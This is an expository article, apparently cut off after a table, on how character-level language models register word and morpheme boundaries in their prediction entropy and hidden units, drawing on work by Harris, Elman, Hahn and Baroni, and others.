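# How Character-Level Language Models Track Word Boundaries and Syllable Structure in Their Hidden Units

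## Why predicting the next character reveals word boundaries

A character-level language model assigns a probability to each possible next character, given all the characters before it. The letters it predicts worst tend to be at the starts of words. After "elepha", English text almost always continues with "nt", but nearly any letter can follow "the" and a space, because thousands of nouns and adjectives could come next. Each further letter rules out candidates, often until only one word is left. Once that word ends, many letters can start the next one.

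Two quantities measure this. Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the character that actually came, so a character with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 costs 2. Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects before it sees the character:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over all possible next characters. Training lowers the average surprisal over a text, in bits per character.

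### A language of four words

Suppose a language has only the words "the", "cat", "car" and "sat". Each is equally likely to come next, whatever came before, and writers leave no spaces. A perfect model of this language reads "thecar" from the start of a text:

| Letter that comes | What could have come | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t 1/4, c 1/2, s 1/4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| h | h | 0 | 0 |
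| e | e | 0 | 0 |
| c | t 1/4, c 1/2, s 1/4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a | a | 0 | 0 |
| r | t 1/2, r 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing one of four equally likely words conveys 2 bits of information. On average, the first letter provides 1.5 bits and the third provides the other 0.5, because half of the words begin with "ca" and the third letter of those words provides 1 bit.

In this example, entropy can be used to locate the word boundary, but surprisal can't. The "c" of "car" starts a word and the "r" falls inside one, yet both have a surprisal of 1 bit, because half the words in the vocabulary begin with "c". Entropy is 1.5 bits at both word starts and 1 bit at the choice between "cat" and "car", so a threshold of 1.25 bits splits "thecar" only between "the" and "car". (A rule that cuts wherever entropy rises would also cut before the "r".) Entropy is also available earlier. It depends only on the letters already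 read, so a network can in principle compute it while still on the "e" of "the". Surprisal can't be computed until the network reads the "c", which is one letter too late to mark the end of "the".

This example makes entropy look like a more reliable sign of word boundaries than it is, though, because no word in it is the beginning of another. If we add "they" as a fifth equally likely word, a perfect model must give half its probability after "the" to "y" and spread the other half over the first letters of a new word. The entropy there is 1.76 bits, compared with 1.52 bits at an unambiguous word start, such as the one after "cat". When the text continues with "y", the point of greatest uncertainty is therefore inside a word, even though the model has made no mistake.

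The 1.76 bits are the sum of 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the word has ended and half of the 1.52 bits of uncertainty about which letter starts the next word if it has. In text without spaces, both add to a model's prediction loss, and they may peak at different positions.

### Counting successors

The idea is older than neural language models. In 1955 the linguist Zellig Harris published a procedure for finding the boundaries of words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) in an utterance transcribed as phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. The obituary *Zellig S. Harris* (1994) explains that nearly any phoneme can begin a word, but the first restricts the second, and the first two restrict the third. A new word begins where freedom of choice is greatest again.

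Harris took the opening phonemes of a test utterance, found all the utterances in a large collection that began with exactly the same phonemes, and counted how many different phonemes came next. For "He's clever" he found 11 different phonemes after "He's c" and 7 after "He's cl". He estimated that English allows about 29 choices for the first phoneme of a word, then roughly 6 to 18 for the second, 2 to 15 for the third, 1 to 10 for the fourth, and 1 to 3 for each one after that until the morpheme ends. Cutting wherever this count peaks divides "He's quicker" into "he", "s", "quick" and "er". This division is finer than one into words, which is a first sign that predictability follows morphemes as well.

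Harris's count ignores frequency, so a successor that occurs once has the same weight as one that occurs constantly. Entropy can be thought of as the same count weighted by frequency. For "thecar" in the four-word language, Harris's counts would be 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, which rank the six positions in the same order as the entropies. The method also fails where entropy does. In "The silo walls were up", it splits "silo" because the opening sounds are also those of "the sigh". Harris knew this and proposed counting backwards from the end of the utterance as a further check, but for "silo" the backward count peaks at the same wrong place.

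Goriely and Buttery (2025) write in *BabyLM's First Words* that most later computational models of word segmentation rest on the same principle. They tested segmentation by prediction in 31 languages, and they point out that some recent byte-level models use entropy to group text. (A byte-level model predicts bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters.)

### Elman's network

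Harris made his counts from a collection of utterances. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, asked whether a small network could extract the same information by prediction alone.

The recurrent models in this field descend from his network, which reads one letter at a time. Each letter activates a layer of 20 hidden units, and these activate the output, which is the network's prediction of the next letter. A hidden unit's value at each letter is its activation, and all the activations together make up the network's hidden state. Before the next letter comes in, the network copies the 20 hidden activations into 20 context units, which then feed into the hidden layer together with the new letter. These 20 copied values are the network's only memory of earlier letters.

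Elman used a sentence generator with a 15-word vocabulary to produce 200 sentences of four to nine words each. He joined them into a single stream of 1,270 words, or 4,963 letters, with no gaps between words or sentences, so it contained strings like "manyyearsagoaboyandgirl". He replaced each letter with a random 5-bit vector, so the vectors gave no information about which letters were vowels or which tended to end words. He then trained the network on ten passes through the stream.

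Its error was still fairly high at that point. Elman thought this unavoidable, since the order of the words was random enough that only memorising the sequence would have brought the error very low, and ten passes were far too few for that. But the error had a shape. It was high at the onset of each new word and fell as more of the word came in. (An earlier simulation in the same paper, with made-up syllables, gave a similar saw-tooth for consonants and vowels.)

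Elman's curve plots the root mean squared difference between the network's output and the code of the letter that actually came next. This error is related to surprisal, not entropy, and it also depends on the arbitrary code assigned to each letter. In his table, "r" is 10010 and "s" is 10011, so a network that divides its prediction between them is off on only one of the five bits. If it divides its prediction between "a" (00001) and "n" (01110), it is off on four. Some of the rises and falls within words probably come from these codes rather than from the structure of English.

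Elman described the boundaries as graded and relative, because the error reflects co-occurrence statistics. His example of an ambiguous case is the "y" in "they", since "the" could already be a complete word. The fifth word above created the same difficulty. He also expected the opposite mistake, in which words that often appear together are treated as a single unit, and he compared this to young children treating a stock phrase as one word.

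Elman also stated explicitly that the simulation is not a model of how people acquire words. Prediction is not the main goal of someone learning a language, and the co-occurrence of sounds is only part of what makes a word. The situation in which people say a word and the words around it matter just as much for tying its sounds to a meaning. He claimed that the signal contains information that could serve as a cue to boundaries, and that a simple recurrent network can extract it. His evidence supports this limited claim. He showed a stretch of the error curve and reported that the sequences between peaks correlate highly with words, but he did not count how many boundaries a learner would find this way, and the vocabulary had only fifteen words.

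### Predicting the end of an utterance

Error is an indirect sign of a boundary. Christiansen, Allen and Seidenberg (1998), in *Learning to Segment Speech Using Multiple Cues*, had their network predict a more direct sign, the end of an utterance. Fluent speech has no equivalent of the space between printed words, but the end of an utterance is always the end of a word. A network that learns which sounds come before the end of an utterance should give some probability to an ending whenever those sounds occur, even mid-utterance, where only a word has ended. Christiansen, Conway and Curtin, in *Multiple-Cue Integration in Language Acquisition*, a later account of the model, give the example of an utterance that ends with "speech". The network learns from it that "eech" can come last, which is evidence for a boundary after "each" in "yet each child".

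The model was an Elman network that made a single pass through 8,181 utterances adults had addressed to infants between 6 and 16 weeks old. The utterances contained 24,648 words, 814 of them distinct. They averaged three words each, so about one word in three ended an utterance, which gave the network plenty of examples to generalise from. At every phoneme, the network had to predict the next phoneme, whether the utterance was over, and the level of stress. Its input did not mark the boundaries between words. The researchers counted a word boundary wherever the activation of the utterance-end output was above its average for the corpus.

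On 927 new utterances, 42.7% of the words that the network with stress information marked off were real words (accuracy), and it found 44.9% of the words in the utterances (completeness). A version without stress information scored 38.7% and 41.0%. Stress made more difference for words that had not occurred in training. The network with stress information isolated 23 of 50 such words, and the one without it isolated 11.

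The abstract of the 1998 paper describes the network as identifying word boundaries "reliably", which seems too strong for a network that missed more than half the words. But the scoring is strict, because a word counts only if both its edges are right and no cut falls inside it. Dividing "the dogs chase the cat" into "the", "dog", "s", "chase", "thec" and "at" places three of the four boundaries between words correctly, but earns credit for only two of the five words.

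Allen and Christiansen (1996), in *Integrating Multiple Cues in Word Segmentation*, had tried the idea earlier on letters, using an artificial language of fifteen three-syllable words such as "tibupa". They trained the network on utterances of two to six words, each ending in a marker, then removed the markers and ran the text through again. With only the letters as input, the network's output for the utterance-end marker was still clearly higher at the ends of words than elsewhere.

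The designers built this output into the network and trained it on utterance ends, so it differs from a hidden unit that learns to track word ends without supervision. Word ends weren't marked in training, but the network learned to raise the output there too, though more weakly than at utterance ends.

### When the spaces stay in

The same unevenness appears in far larger models. Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, trained a transformer, a network that looks back at earlier characters directly where a recurrent one carries a summary forward. It had 64 layers and about 235 million parameters, saw 512 characters at a time, and learned from 90 million characters of English Wikipedia, cut down to the 26 lowercase letters and the space. It reached 1.13 bits per character, a record at the time. (The record did not last: *Augmenting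 Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) lists scores of 1.07 and 1.08 on the same text.)

Al-Rfou and colleagues gave the model a passage about Mary, Queen of Scots and, at each character of the true continuation, measured the entropy, the surprisal (which they call loss), and the correct character's rank by predicted probability. The model was least certain at the first character of a word and became more confident and more often correct as the word went on.

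The end of the passage, which breaks off at "this could have been pr", shows how quickly the choice narrows. Al-Rfou and colleagues listed every completion of the word that the model gave a probability above 0.001. There were 36, all of them real or at least plausible English words. "Proven" came first with 0.529. So after two letters and a good deal of context, encoding the rest of that word and the space after it would have taken less than 1 bit.

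This result is limited as evidence about finding word boundaries because, as Goriely and Buttery note, the model trained on text with spaces and nobody used its error to segment text. A model that has just read a space does not need to infer that a word is starting. The peak at the next letter therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about which word comes next, while uncertainty about whether the previous word has ended affects the prediction of the space. The result still shows that word starts are hard to predict even when the boundary is marked.

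A further test on the same passage suggests that spelling is not the main reason. Al-Rfou and colleagues replaced a name in the text with the nonsense string "zjakdmu bmijwxn", which appeared again 434 characters later. The model did not predict the "z" the second time, but it then predicted the rest of "zjakdmu" correctly, although no English word continues that way. In the second half of the name, it ranked "b" second and predicted the remaining letters correctly. Once the model had the first letter, it could identify the string and copy the rest. This is only one passage, and the paper does not report corpus-wide averages for first and later letters, but the pattern is consistent with Harris's counts and Elman's error curve.

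### What a model gains by keeping its place

Prediction is difficult at word boundaries. In text without spaces, information about where a word ends also improves prediction.

In the original four-word language, a model that uses only the last letter cannot distinguish a "t" that starts "the", which must be followed by "h", from a "t" that ends "cat" or "sat", which is followed by a new word. Over a long text, one "t" in three starts "the", so the model's best prediction after "t" is 1/3 each for "h" and "c" and 1/6 each for "t" and "s", an entropy of 1.92 bits. If the model also tracks whether the "t" began or ended a word, the entropy is 0 in the first case and 1.5 bits in the second, or 1 bit on average. Because a quarter of all letters in this language are "t", this reduction of 0.92 bits per "t" lowers the average across the text from 0.96 to 0.73 bits per character. A perfect model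 would reach 0.67.

Training favors any change in the network that reduces prediction error in this way, so we can expect a model that learns only to predict letters to develop some internal record of its place in the word. Training doesn't dictate the form of that record. One hidden unit could switch on at the ends of words, or the information could be spread over hundreds of units. In this toy language, the network doesn't need to record boundaries at all, because remembering one more letter gives it the same information. A "t" after "a" always ends a word, and any other "t" begins one.

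Peaks in error or entropy cannot show which of these possibilities is correct, because they are computed from the output probabilities, and networks with quite different hidden states can produce the same probabilities. Harris got his peaks from counts over a collection of utterances, a method that uses no hidden units.

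## Single units that fire at the ends of words

Researchers have to measure the activations in a network's hidden state to find out whether it records word boundaries in one unit or in many. The simplest thing to look for is a single unit that behaves differently at the ends of words. In 2017, Radford and colleagues had already found a unit in a character-level model that tracked sentiment, meaning whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, reported a unit that seemed to track word boundaries.

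### A unit found through its strongest contexts

Their model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with one layer of 256 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it overwrites. They trained it on the first 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, minus a random tenth they held out, and kept the spaces as ordinary characters.

When Kementchedjhieva and Lopez sampled text from the model, about one word in 20 was not a real English word. Some of the invented words followed regular English patterns, such as "breaked" and "indicatement", the source of the paper's title. A model that attaches "-ment" to "indicate" can probably detect where "indicate" ends, and the researchers looked in the hidden units for how it does this.

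They ran the training text through the model again and recorded every unit's activation after each character. For each unit, they kept the five contexts in which its activation was largest in absolute value. About 40 of the 256 units had a pattern that a person could interpret. One responded to closing punctuation marks. Another peaked on word beginnings such as "concentra" and "introdu", which usually continue with "-tion" or "-ction". A third, which they named the word unit, peaked on the last letters of words such as "predictions", "relativism", "contributions" and "connections".

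Five contexts are weak evidence for naming a unit. Three of the four words above end in "-ions", so judging by the list alone, the unit could just as well be detecting that ending. The punctuation unit is similarly ambiguous, because in all five of its strongest contexts the mark directly follows a year, as in "in 1921." The better evidence for a word unit is how its activation changes over ordinary text.

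Kementchedjhieva and Lopez plotted the unit's activation over the fragment "its daily paper) grew accordingly". Many of the peaks fell on the last letter of a word. The activation also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", but not at the closing bracket.

### Why a correlation of 0.08 matters

In text with spaces, a unit might peak at the ends of words only because it raises the probability of a space. A space usually follows the last letter of a word, and the model has to predict that space like any other character.

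The missing peak at the bracket counts against the idea that the unit predicts spaces, since a closing bracket is a good sign that a space is coming. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also measured the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the model gave to a space as the next character. If the unit predicted spaces, the two should rise and fall together, but their correlation over the whole training set was only 0.08, so one explains less than 1% of the variance in the other. They concluded that the unit more plausibly signals the end of a familiar, repeated string. For example, "according" is complete at its "g" whether a space or "-ly" comes next.

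However, the low correlation between the unit's activation and the probability of a space is also a problem for the claim that the unit marks the ends of words. A reasonably good model gives a space a high probability at most real word ends and a low one in most other places, so a unit that followed word ends closely should correlate with that probability, whatever its function. A value of 0.08 suggests that the activation is also high in many places where a space is unlikely, or that it varies a lot for unrelated reasons. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez didn't report how strongly the unit correlates with word ends. Their figure is good evidence that the unit is not a space predictor, but it is also a reason to doubt that "word unit" is an accurate name.

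### Morphemes that look like words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez then tested whether the hidden state as a whole contains information about morpheme boundaries. They froze the language model and trained a second LSTM to predict, from the model's hidden state after each character, whether a morpheme ended there. They used 2,275 words with reference segmentations, a tenth of them for testing. Because the model's activations depend on context, they presented each word after up to 15 different passages that preceded it in Wikipedia.

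They scored the result by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of real boundaries that the system finds). For boundaries inside words, F1 was 53.3. A dedicated segmentation system by Ruokolainen and colleagues had reached 86.5, but that system could also use the letters after each position. The overall score hides a large difference between two kinds of boundary:

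| Position | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpheme boundary where a word could end | drink+ing | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Morpheme boundary where no word could end | dis+like | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| Actual end of a word | | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The model learns about morphemes largely by learning about words. It correctly splits "actions" into "act", "ion" and "s", and both "act" and "action" are words. It wrongly splits "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". The morpheme "ant" never occurred in the second LSTM's training data, so the language model must have supplied the information that "ant" can stand alone. One exception is "acquisition", which the system correctly split into "acquisit" and "ion" although "acquisit" is not a word. The suffix "-ion" is extremely common, with 18,945 occurrences in the data, and one of the 40 readable units seems to respond to the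 strings that come before it.

The score is much higher at actual word ends than at places where a word could have ended but didn't, and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez attribute this to context. After "the Himalayan regions of", where "in" would be ungrammatical, the system made no cut after the "in" of "intensely", even though "in" is one of the most frequent words in English. After "the English term propaganda", where "in" is a possible next word, it made a cut after the "in" of "included". These are only two examples, but they suggest that the hidden state reflects how likely a word is to end at that point, given the sentence so far, and not merely whether the last few letters form a word.

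The second LSTM read all 256 units, so this test doesn't show that the word unit supplied the information. The evidence linking the two is that both respond to words and to morphemes that look like words. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez cautioned that the finding may not generalise, since even a different random initialisation can change how an otherwise identical model processes its input. They described themselves as lucky to have found such an interpretable model and asked for tests of whether the word unit is a reliable finding.

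### The same search without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, looked for such units in six more networks. They trained the networks on text without spaces so that, like children learning a language, the networks would get no explicit clues to where words begin and end. This also helps clarify the role of a boundary unit, a unit whose activation separates the last characters of words from other characters. Hahn and Baroni point out that the earlier unit might mainly have predicted spaces, but a model trained without spaces would not learn to predict them.

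Hahn and Baroni trained an LSTM and a simple recurrent (Elman) network on each of the English, German and Italian Wikipedias, which contained 2,333 million, 819 million and 463 million words respectively, all in lower case. The English LSTM had three layers of 1,024 units, and the German and Italian LSTMs had two. The Elman networks had two layers of 2,048 units. Training stopped after 72 hours. Hahn and Baroni described the approach as nearly a blank slate, but Goriely and Buttery object that a child never gets anything like billions of written words.

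The English LSTM reached 1.62 bits per character, compared with 1.32 for a version trained with spaces. Most of this difference arises because spaces are easy to predict and lower the average. If words average five letters, the model without spaces uses about 8.1 bits per word (5 × 1.62) and the one with spaces about 7.9 (6 × 1.32), so removing the spaces made the text only slightly harder to predict.

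Hahn and Baroni kept punctuation in the text because they thought it plays a role similar to intonation and rhythm in speech. The text therefore still marks some word ends, since the letter before a comma or full stop is almost always the last in its word. The network of Christiansen and colleagues learned from a similar clue, the ends of utterances.

To find boundary units, Hahn and Baroni took 10,000 random positions from the training text, half at the last character of a word and half at other characters. For every unit, they computed the Pearson correlation between its activation and a variable that is 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere. The best unit in each LSTM had a correlation of 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian. In the simple networks, the best units reached 0.40 for English and 0.46 for both German and Italian.

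The balanced sample raises these values. In running text, where perhaps one letter in five ends a word, a unit whose activation differs by the same amount between word ends and other positions would have a correlation of about 0.49 instead of 0.58.

The best of a thousand units will show some correlation with word boundaries by luck. With 10,000 independent positions, the correlation of an unrelated unit has a standard error of about 0.01 around zero. The largest of a thousand such correlations, ignoring sign, would typically be about 3.4 standard errors from zero. Even among all 3,072 units of the English LSTM, the largest would be just below 0.04. The weakest of the six boundary units has a correlation ten times as large.

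Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, but a unit can reach such values just by responding to particular letters. In the four-word language of "the", "cat", "car" and "sat", half of all word-final letters are "t", compared with one in eight of the others. A unit that was on for every "t" and off for every other letter would have a correlation of 0.40 with word ends in a balanced sample, the same as the best unit in the simple English network. Letters in real English are spread much more evenly, so the effect of letter identity there must be smaller. A probe should still control for it, because the correlation alone does not.

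Hahn and Baroni found that very few units in each network correlated highly with word boundaries, and took this as evidence of specialisation. They didn't publish how many such units there were or the correlation for the second-best unit. Because some unit will always rank first, a clear gap between it and the next would be better evidence of a dedicated boundary unit than the top correlation alone.

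### From correlation to accuracy

A correlation of 0.58 is hard to picture, but we can convert it into the share of positions that the unit would classify correctly. Suppose that the unit's activations are normally distributed at word ends and also elsewhere, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two means are $d$ standard deviations apart. In a balanced sample, the covariance between the activation and the 0/1 variable is $d\sigma/4$. The 0/1 variable has a standard deviation of 1/2, and the activation over the whole sample has one of $\sigma\sqrt{1+d^2/4}$. Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

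$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The best threshold is halfway between the two means. Each mean is then $d/2$ standard deviations from the threshold, so the share of positions on the correct side is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the English LSTM, $d$ is 1.42 and the expected accuracy is $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 76%.

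In a comparable experiment, Hahn and Baroni trained a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold on the boundary unit's activation, on 1,000 positions from held-out Wikipedia text and tested it on a million others. Half of the positions were word ends, so guessing would score 50%. No word or beginning of a word in the test data had occurred in the classifier's training data. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the full hidden layer.

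| Network | Correlation of best unit | Expected accuracy (%) | Reported, one unit (%) | Reported, full layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 0.58 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| LSTM, German | 0.69 | 83.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| LSTM, Italian | 0.57 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Simple, English | 0.40 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
| Simple, German | 0.46 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Simple, Italian | 0.46 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

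The expected and reported accuracies for one unit differ by at most three percentage points in all six networks. The correlation and the accuracy are therefore best read as two descriptions of the same separation rather than as independent pieces of evidence for a boundary unit. The classifier does show that the separation also exists in text that was not used to choose the unit.

The conversion also explains how Hahn and Baroni first missed these units. According to a footnote, an early version of their analysis counted only units with a correlation of at least 0.70, a limit they had chosen arbitrarily, and a reviewer encouraged them to look again. A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, which is a high bar for a single unit out of a thousand or more, and the German unit fell short of the limit by 0.01. *Tabula nearly rasa* (Baroni and Hahn, 2018), a talk on an earlier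 stage of the project, reported no boundary unit at all.

### One unit against the full layer

A classifier that uses only the single unit achieves much of the above-chance performance of one that uses the whole LSTM layer. In English, the single unit scores 27.5 points above chance, which is 69% of the full layer's 40 points. In Italian, the share is 78%. The single LSTM unit also does about as well as the full layer of a simple network, scoring 77.5% against 76.8% in English and 75.5% against 75.9% in Italian.

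In German, the single unit scores higher than the full layer, 80.8% to 79.7%. The full layer includes the boundary unit, so its classifier could have matched 80.8% by ignoring all the other units. It probably scored lower because it had to fit at least 1,024 weights to only 1,000 examples and picked up accidental patterns. If so, the full-layer scores in the other languages are probably too low as well, and the single unit's share of the available information is smaller than 69% or 78%.

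Hahn and Baroni also tested both classifiers on ordinary running text, where word ends are a minority and words may occur in both training and test data. Here they reported F1:

| Network | F1, one unit | F1, full layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 5.3 |
| LSTM, German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 5.3 |
| LSTM, Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 6.6 |
| Simple, English | 65.6 | 90.5 | 24.9 |
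| Simple, German | 70.4 | 85.0 | 14.6 |
| Simple, Italian | 71.3 | 91.5 | 20.2 |

If one letter in five ends a word, a classifier that calls every letter a word end has an F1 of 33, so all of these scores are well above that. The LSTM units come within seven points of the full layer. In the simple networks, the gap ranges from 15 points in German to 25 in English, so they seem to hold much of their boundary information outside the best unit. (Hahn and Baroni caution that all the networks trained for the same length of time and may have been at different stages of learning, which makes it hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the LSTM's gates.)

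The scores for single units on running text are surprisingly high given their accuracy on balanced data. The English LSTM unit classified 77.5% of the balanced positions correctly. If it were equally accurate at word ends and elsewhere, then in 100 letters of running text with 20 word ends, it would detect 15.5 of the word ends and raise 18 false alarms among the other 80 letters. Its F1 would be about 58, but the reported figure is 87.7. The unit could reach 87.7 by detecting 88% of the word ends and raising false alarms at only 3% of other letters, but its accuracy on balanced data would then be 92%.

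Hahn and Baroni say that the two experiments are too different to compare directly, and one difference is that running text is full of common words. A single threshold can't memorise words, so keeping the training and test words apart can lower its score only by making the test harder, which it does by removing many of the most common words, where the unit may be most reliable. But the correlation was computed from 10,000 positions that included common words at their natural frequency, and it also implies an accuracy of about 76%. The activations might be far from normally distributed, in which case the close match in the earlier table is partly a coincidence. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the balanced results are safer to rely on.

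### Where the peaks fall

Hahn and Baroni plotted the activations of the LSTM units over random 40-character strings. In all three languages, most peaks were at word ends, and many of the others were at smaller boundaries. In the English string "It was co-produced with Martin Buttrich over at", the activation peaked after "co-" and, more weakly, after "pro". It also peaked after "but" in "Buttrich", where the network, reading from left to right, could not yet rule out the word "but". The same difficulty arises with "the" in "they".

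In German, the activation peaked after "haupt", "auf" and "gabe", the three parts of the compound "Hauptaufgabe" ("main task"). In Italian, it stayed low at some real word boundaries, such as those inside the fixed phrase "in seguito a" ("following") and "Sommo Pontefice", a title of the Pope.

To see whether such cases were typical, Hahn and Baroni listed the most common errors of the one-threshold classifier on the balanced German data. Of the 30 word boundaries it missed most often, 24 were in frequent sequences of grammatical words, many of which work almost as single words, such as "bis zu" ("up to") and "je nach" ("depending on"). Three were in city names, such as Los Angeles. The other three were between "Bau" ("building") and "von", "der" or "des", as in "Bau der Mauer" ("building of the wall").

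Hahn and Baroni also listed the 30 strings of three or more letters that the classifier wrongly split off from the most distinct words. Seven were nouns and other content words that form many compounds, such as "haupt" and "land". Six were prefixes that are also words, such as "auf", and seven were suffixes or close to suffixes. For example, the classifier split "-chaft" from "Wissenschaft" ("science"), where the actual suffix is "-schaft". Four were common function words that appear inside longer words, such as "sie" ("she") in "sieben" ("seven"). Hahn and Baroni had no explanation for three strings, "rie", "run" and "ter".

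The ranking in these lists favors meaningful pieces of language, so the lists are weaker evidence than they seem that the unit responds to such pieces. Prefixes, suffixes and the parts of compounds occur in many different words, so even a classifier that cut words at random would probably have some of them near the top. Common pairs of function words would also be near the top of any list of missed boundaries, just because of their frequency. The lists don't include error rates, which would be a better measure. If the classifier missed the boundary in "Los Angeles" much more often than the average boundary, that would be good evidence that it treats the name as a single piece.

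The earlier talk provides a useful comparison. Baroni and Hahn had segmented English with a classifier that used surprisal, entropy and a measure of how much the preceding text helps to predict the following text, all computed from the model's output probabilities. Its errors were similar. It ran together "newyork", "unitedstates" and "basedon", and it cut "re", "ing" and "land" out of longer words. This classifier had no access to any hidden unit, so the tendency to mix up words, morphemes and fixed phrases probably comes from the statistics of text and is not a peculiarity of the boundary units. (Eight of the 30 strings that it most often cut out in error were consonant-vowel syllables such as "la" and "ma", for which Baroni and Hahn found no good linguistic reason.)

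### What the unit represents

The units in the whitespace-free models cannot be predicting spaces, but they could be predicting punctuation. A comma or full stop can follow the last letter of a word and hardly ever comes earlier, so a unit that raised the probability of punctuation would peak at word ends, as a space predictor would in ordinary text. The absence of peaks inside fixed phrases would also fit, because writers rarely put a comma after "Los" in "Los Angeles". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez measured a correlation of 0.08 with the probability of a space, but Hahn and Baroni did not report the equivalent correlation for punctuation.

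Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's own interpretation, that the unit marks the end of a familiar string, explains many of the observations from both studies. The strings "it", "but" and "according" are all familiar, and so is "Los Angeles" as a whole. It also explains errors that make no sense in terms of grammar. The German classifier cut off "kom" and "kon" in forms of the verbs "kommen" and "können", but also in "Komponist" ("composer") and "Kontakt" ("contact"), where the same letters have nothing to do with those verbs. (Large models trained on tokens, which are chunks of text often as long as a word, may rely on a related kind of recognition. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when such models receive single characters, many of the usual tokens become recoverable from their hidden states.)

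Hahn and Baroni interpret the unit as tracking salient boundaries at several levels, from morphemes to fixed phrases, and describe being a word as a "soft" property that emerges from prediction. Their interpretation overlaps with the view that the unit responds to familiar strings, because morphemes, words and fixed phrases are all familiar strings. The two interpretations differ in what they imply for new words. The unit should do poorly at the end of a new word if it only responds to strings that the network has often read, but it should still work there if the network has learned something more general about how words end.

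The balanced test does not answer this. Hahn and Baroni describe it as a test of generalisation to new words, but the words were new only to the classifier. The language model had trained on hundreds of millions of words or more from the same Wikipedia, which probably included most of the test words many times. An answer would require invented words, such as "landlough" and "underspire", which Kementchedjhieva and Lopez sampled from their model to study suffixes. The suffix "-ment", which attaches to verbs in English, was more than twice as probable after invented verbs as after invented nouns or adjectives, so the model does apply some regularities to words that were not in its training data. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did not report what the word unit does at the ends of these words.

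The unit may instead track the model's uncertainty. Entropy is high at the ends of words, so a unit that followed it would peak in many of the same places as a boundary unit. The two would respond differently where the model is sure that a word has ended and fairly sure what comes next. After "unit" in "the unit of measurement", for example, a boundary unit should respond strongly even if the model strongly expects "of". In "bis zu" and "Los Angeles", where the unit missed the boundary, the next word is easy to guess, so these misses fit the uncertainty explanation at least as well as the idea that the network treats the phrases as single items. Correlating the unit's activation with the model's entropy, separately for word ends and other positions, would help show whether the unit tracks boundaries or uncertainty, but neither study did this.

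## What a probe for word boundaries does and does not show

The classifiers that Hahn and Baroni trained on a full hidden layer are called probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, here whether a character ends a word, from the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. If the probe scores well, the activations at word ends must differ from those elsewhere. The score alone doesn't show where the difference comes from or whether the model uses it.

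### Building the probe

Researchers run text through the frozen model and store the hidden state $h_t$ after each character, together with a label $y_t$ that is 1 at the end of a word and 0 elsewhere. If the model reads text without spaces, the labels come from the original version with spaces. Logistic regression then gives every unit a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid h_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_t + b)}}$$

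Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe is linear because its decision depends only on a weighted sum, so it can't learn a rule such as "one of these two units is active, but not both". The last step is to test the probe on text not used for fitting.

Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) did this in *From phonemes to images* with a network of three layers, each with 1,024 gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The network reads the phonemes of an image caption, without word boundaries, and learns to output a numerical description of the image, so it is not a language model. After rescaling the activations so that all units had the same mean and spread, the researchers fitted one probe per layer on the captions of 5,000 images and tested it on the captions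 of another 5,000. They chose the strength of the weight penalty by cross-validation within the training captions.

### Choices that change the score

Gelderloos and Chrupała kept the natural proportions of the text. A word ended at 29% of phonemes, so a classifier that never predicted a boundary would be right 71% of the time. They also fitted logistic regressions without access to the network, using only the last one to four phonemes (n-grams). In the table, F1 and balanced accuracy are calculated from the published precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy at word ends and the accuracy elsewhere.

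| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never a boundary) | 0.71 | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Layer 3 (top) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Layer 1 (bottom) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Current phoneme | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Last 2 phonemes | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
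| Last 3 phonemes | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Last 4 phonemes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

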